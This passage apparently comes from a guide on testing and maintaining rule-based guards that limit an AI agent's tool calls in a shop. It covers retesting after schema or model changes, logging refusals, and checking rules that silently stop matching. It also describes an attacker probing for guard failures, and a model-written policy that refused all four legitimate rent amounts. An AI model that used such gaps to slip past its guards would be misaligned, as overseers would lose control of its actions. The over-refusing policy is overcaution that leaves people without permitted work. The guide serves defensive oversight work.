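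The formula assumes each trial provides new evidence. Neither 27 versions of the same planted sentence nor 299 refunds of 201 dollars meet that assumption, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. For argument rules, covering different kinds of call matters more than repetition. The formula is more useful for a guard that uses a model's judgement, although an attacker will look for cases where the guard fails.

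### Keeping the rules and tests up to date

The shop should store the tests with the policy and run them whenever someone changes a rule, a schema or a tool's code. An automatic comparison of schemas can catch a new argument, but not a tool that keeps the same arguments and starts forwarding data to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest also comparing the code, the developer's description and the observed network traffic between versions.

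Switching to a new model also requires some retesting. Fixed rules will produce the same result for the same call, but the new model may fill in optional arguments that the old one left blank, so more of its calls may be refused. Policies that a model writes need a full retest. In the rent task, AC4A allowed all four amounts when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policy and refused all four when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

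Once the rules are in force, the shop should record every refusal, with the tool, the rule, the argument that failed and what happened next. The record shouldn't copy customers' data unnecessarily, because the data could then leak from the record too. A sudden rise in refusals after a software update probably means the update broke a rule or a tool. Many slightly different attempts at the same forbidden call may be an attack. Whenever staff confirm a mistaken block or find a harmful call that got through, they should add it to the tests.

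Rules that never block a call also need regular checks. The ban on production changes might go a year without blocking anything because the agent never attempts one, or because a developer renamed `environment` and the rule no longer matches. The log looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to test the rule on a copy of the system with a call it should block. The operator can usually remove an allow rule that has gone unused for months, after checking that no yearly job needs it.
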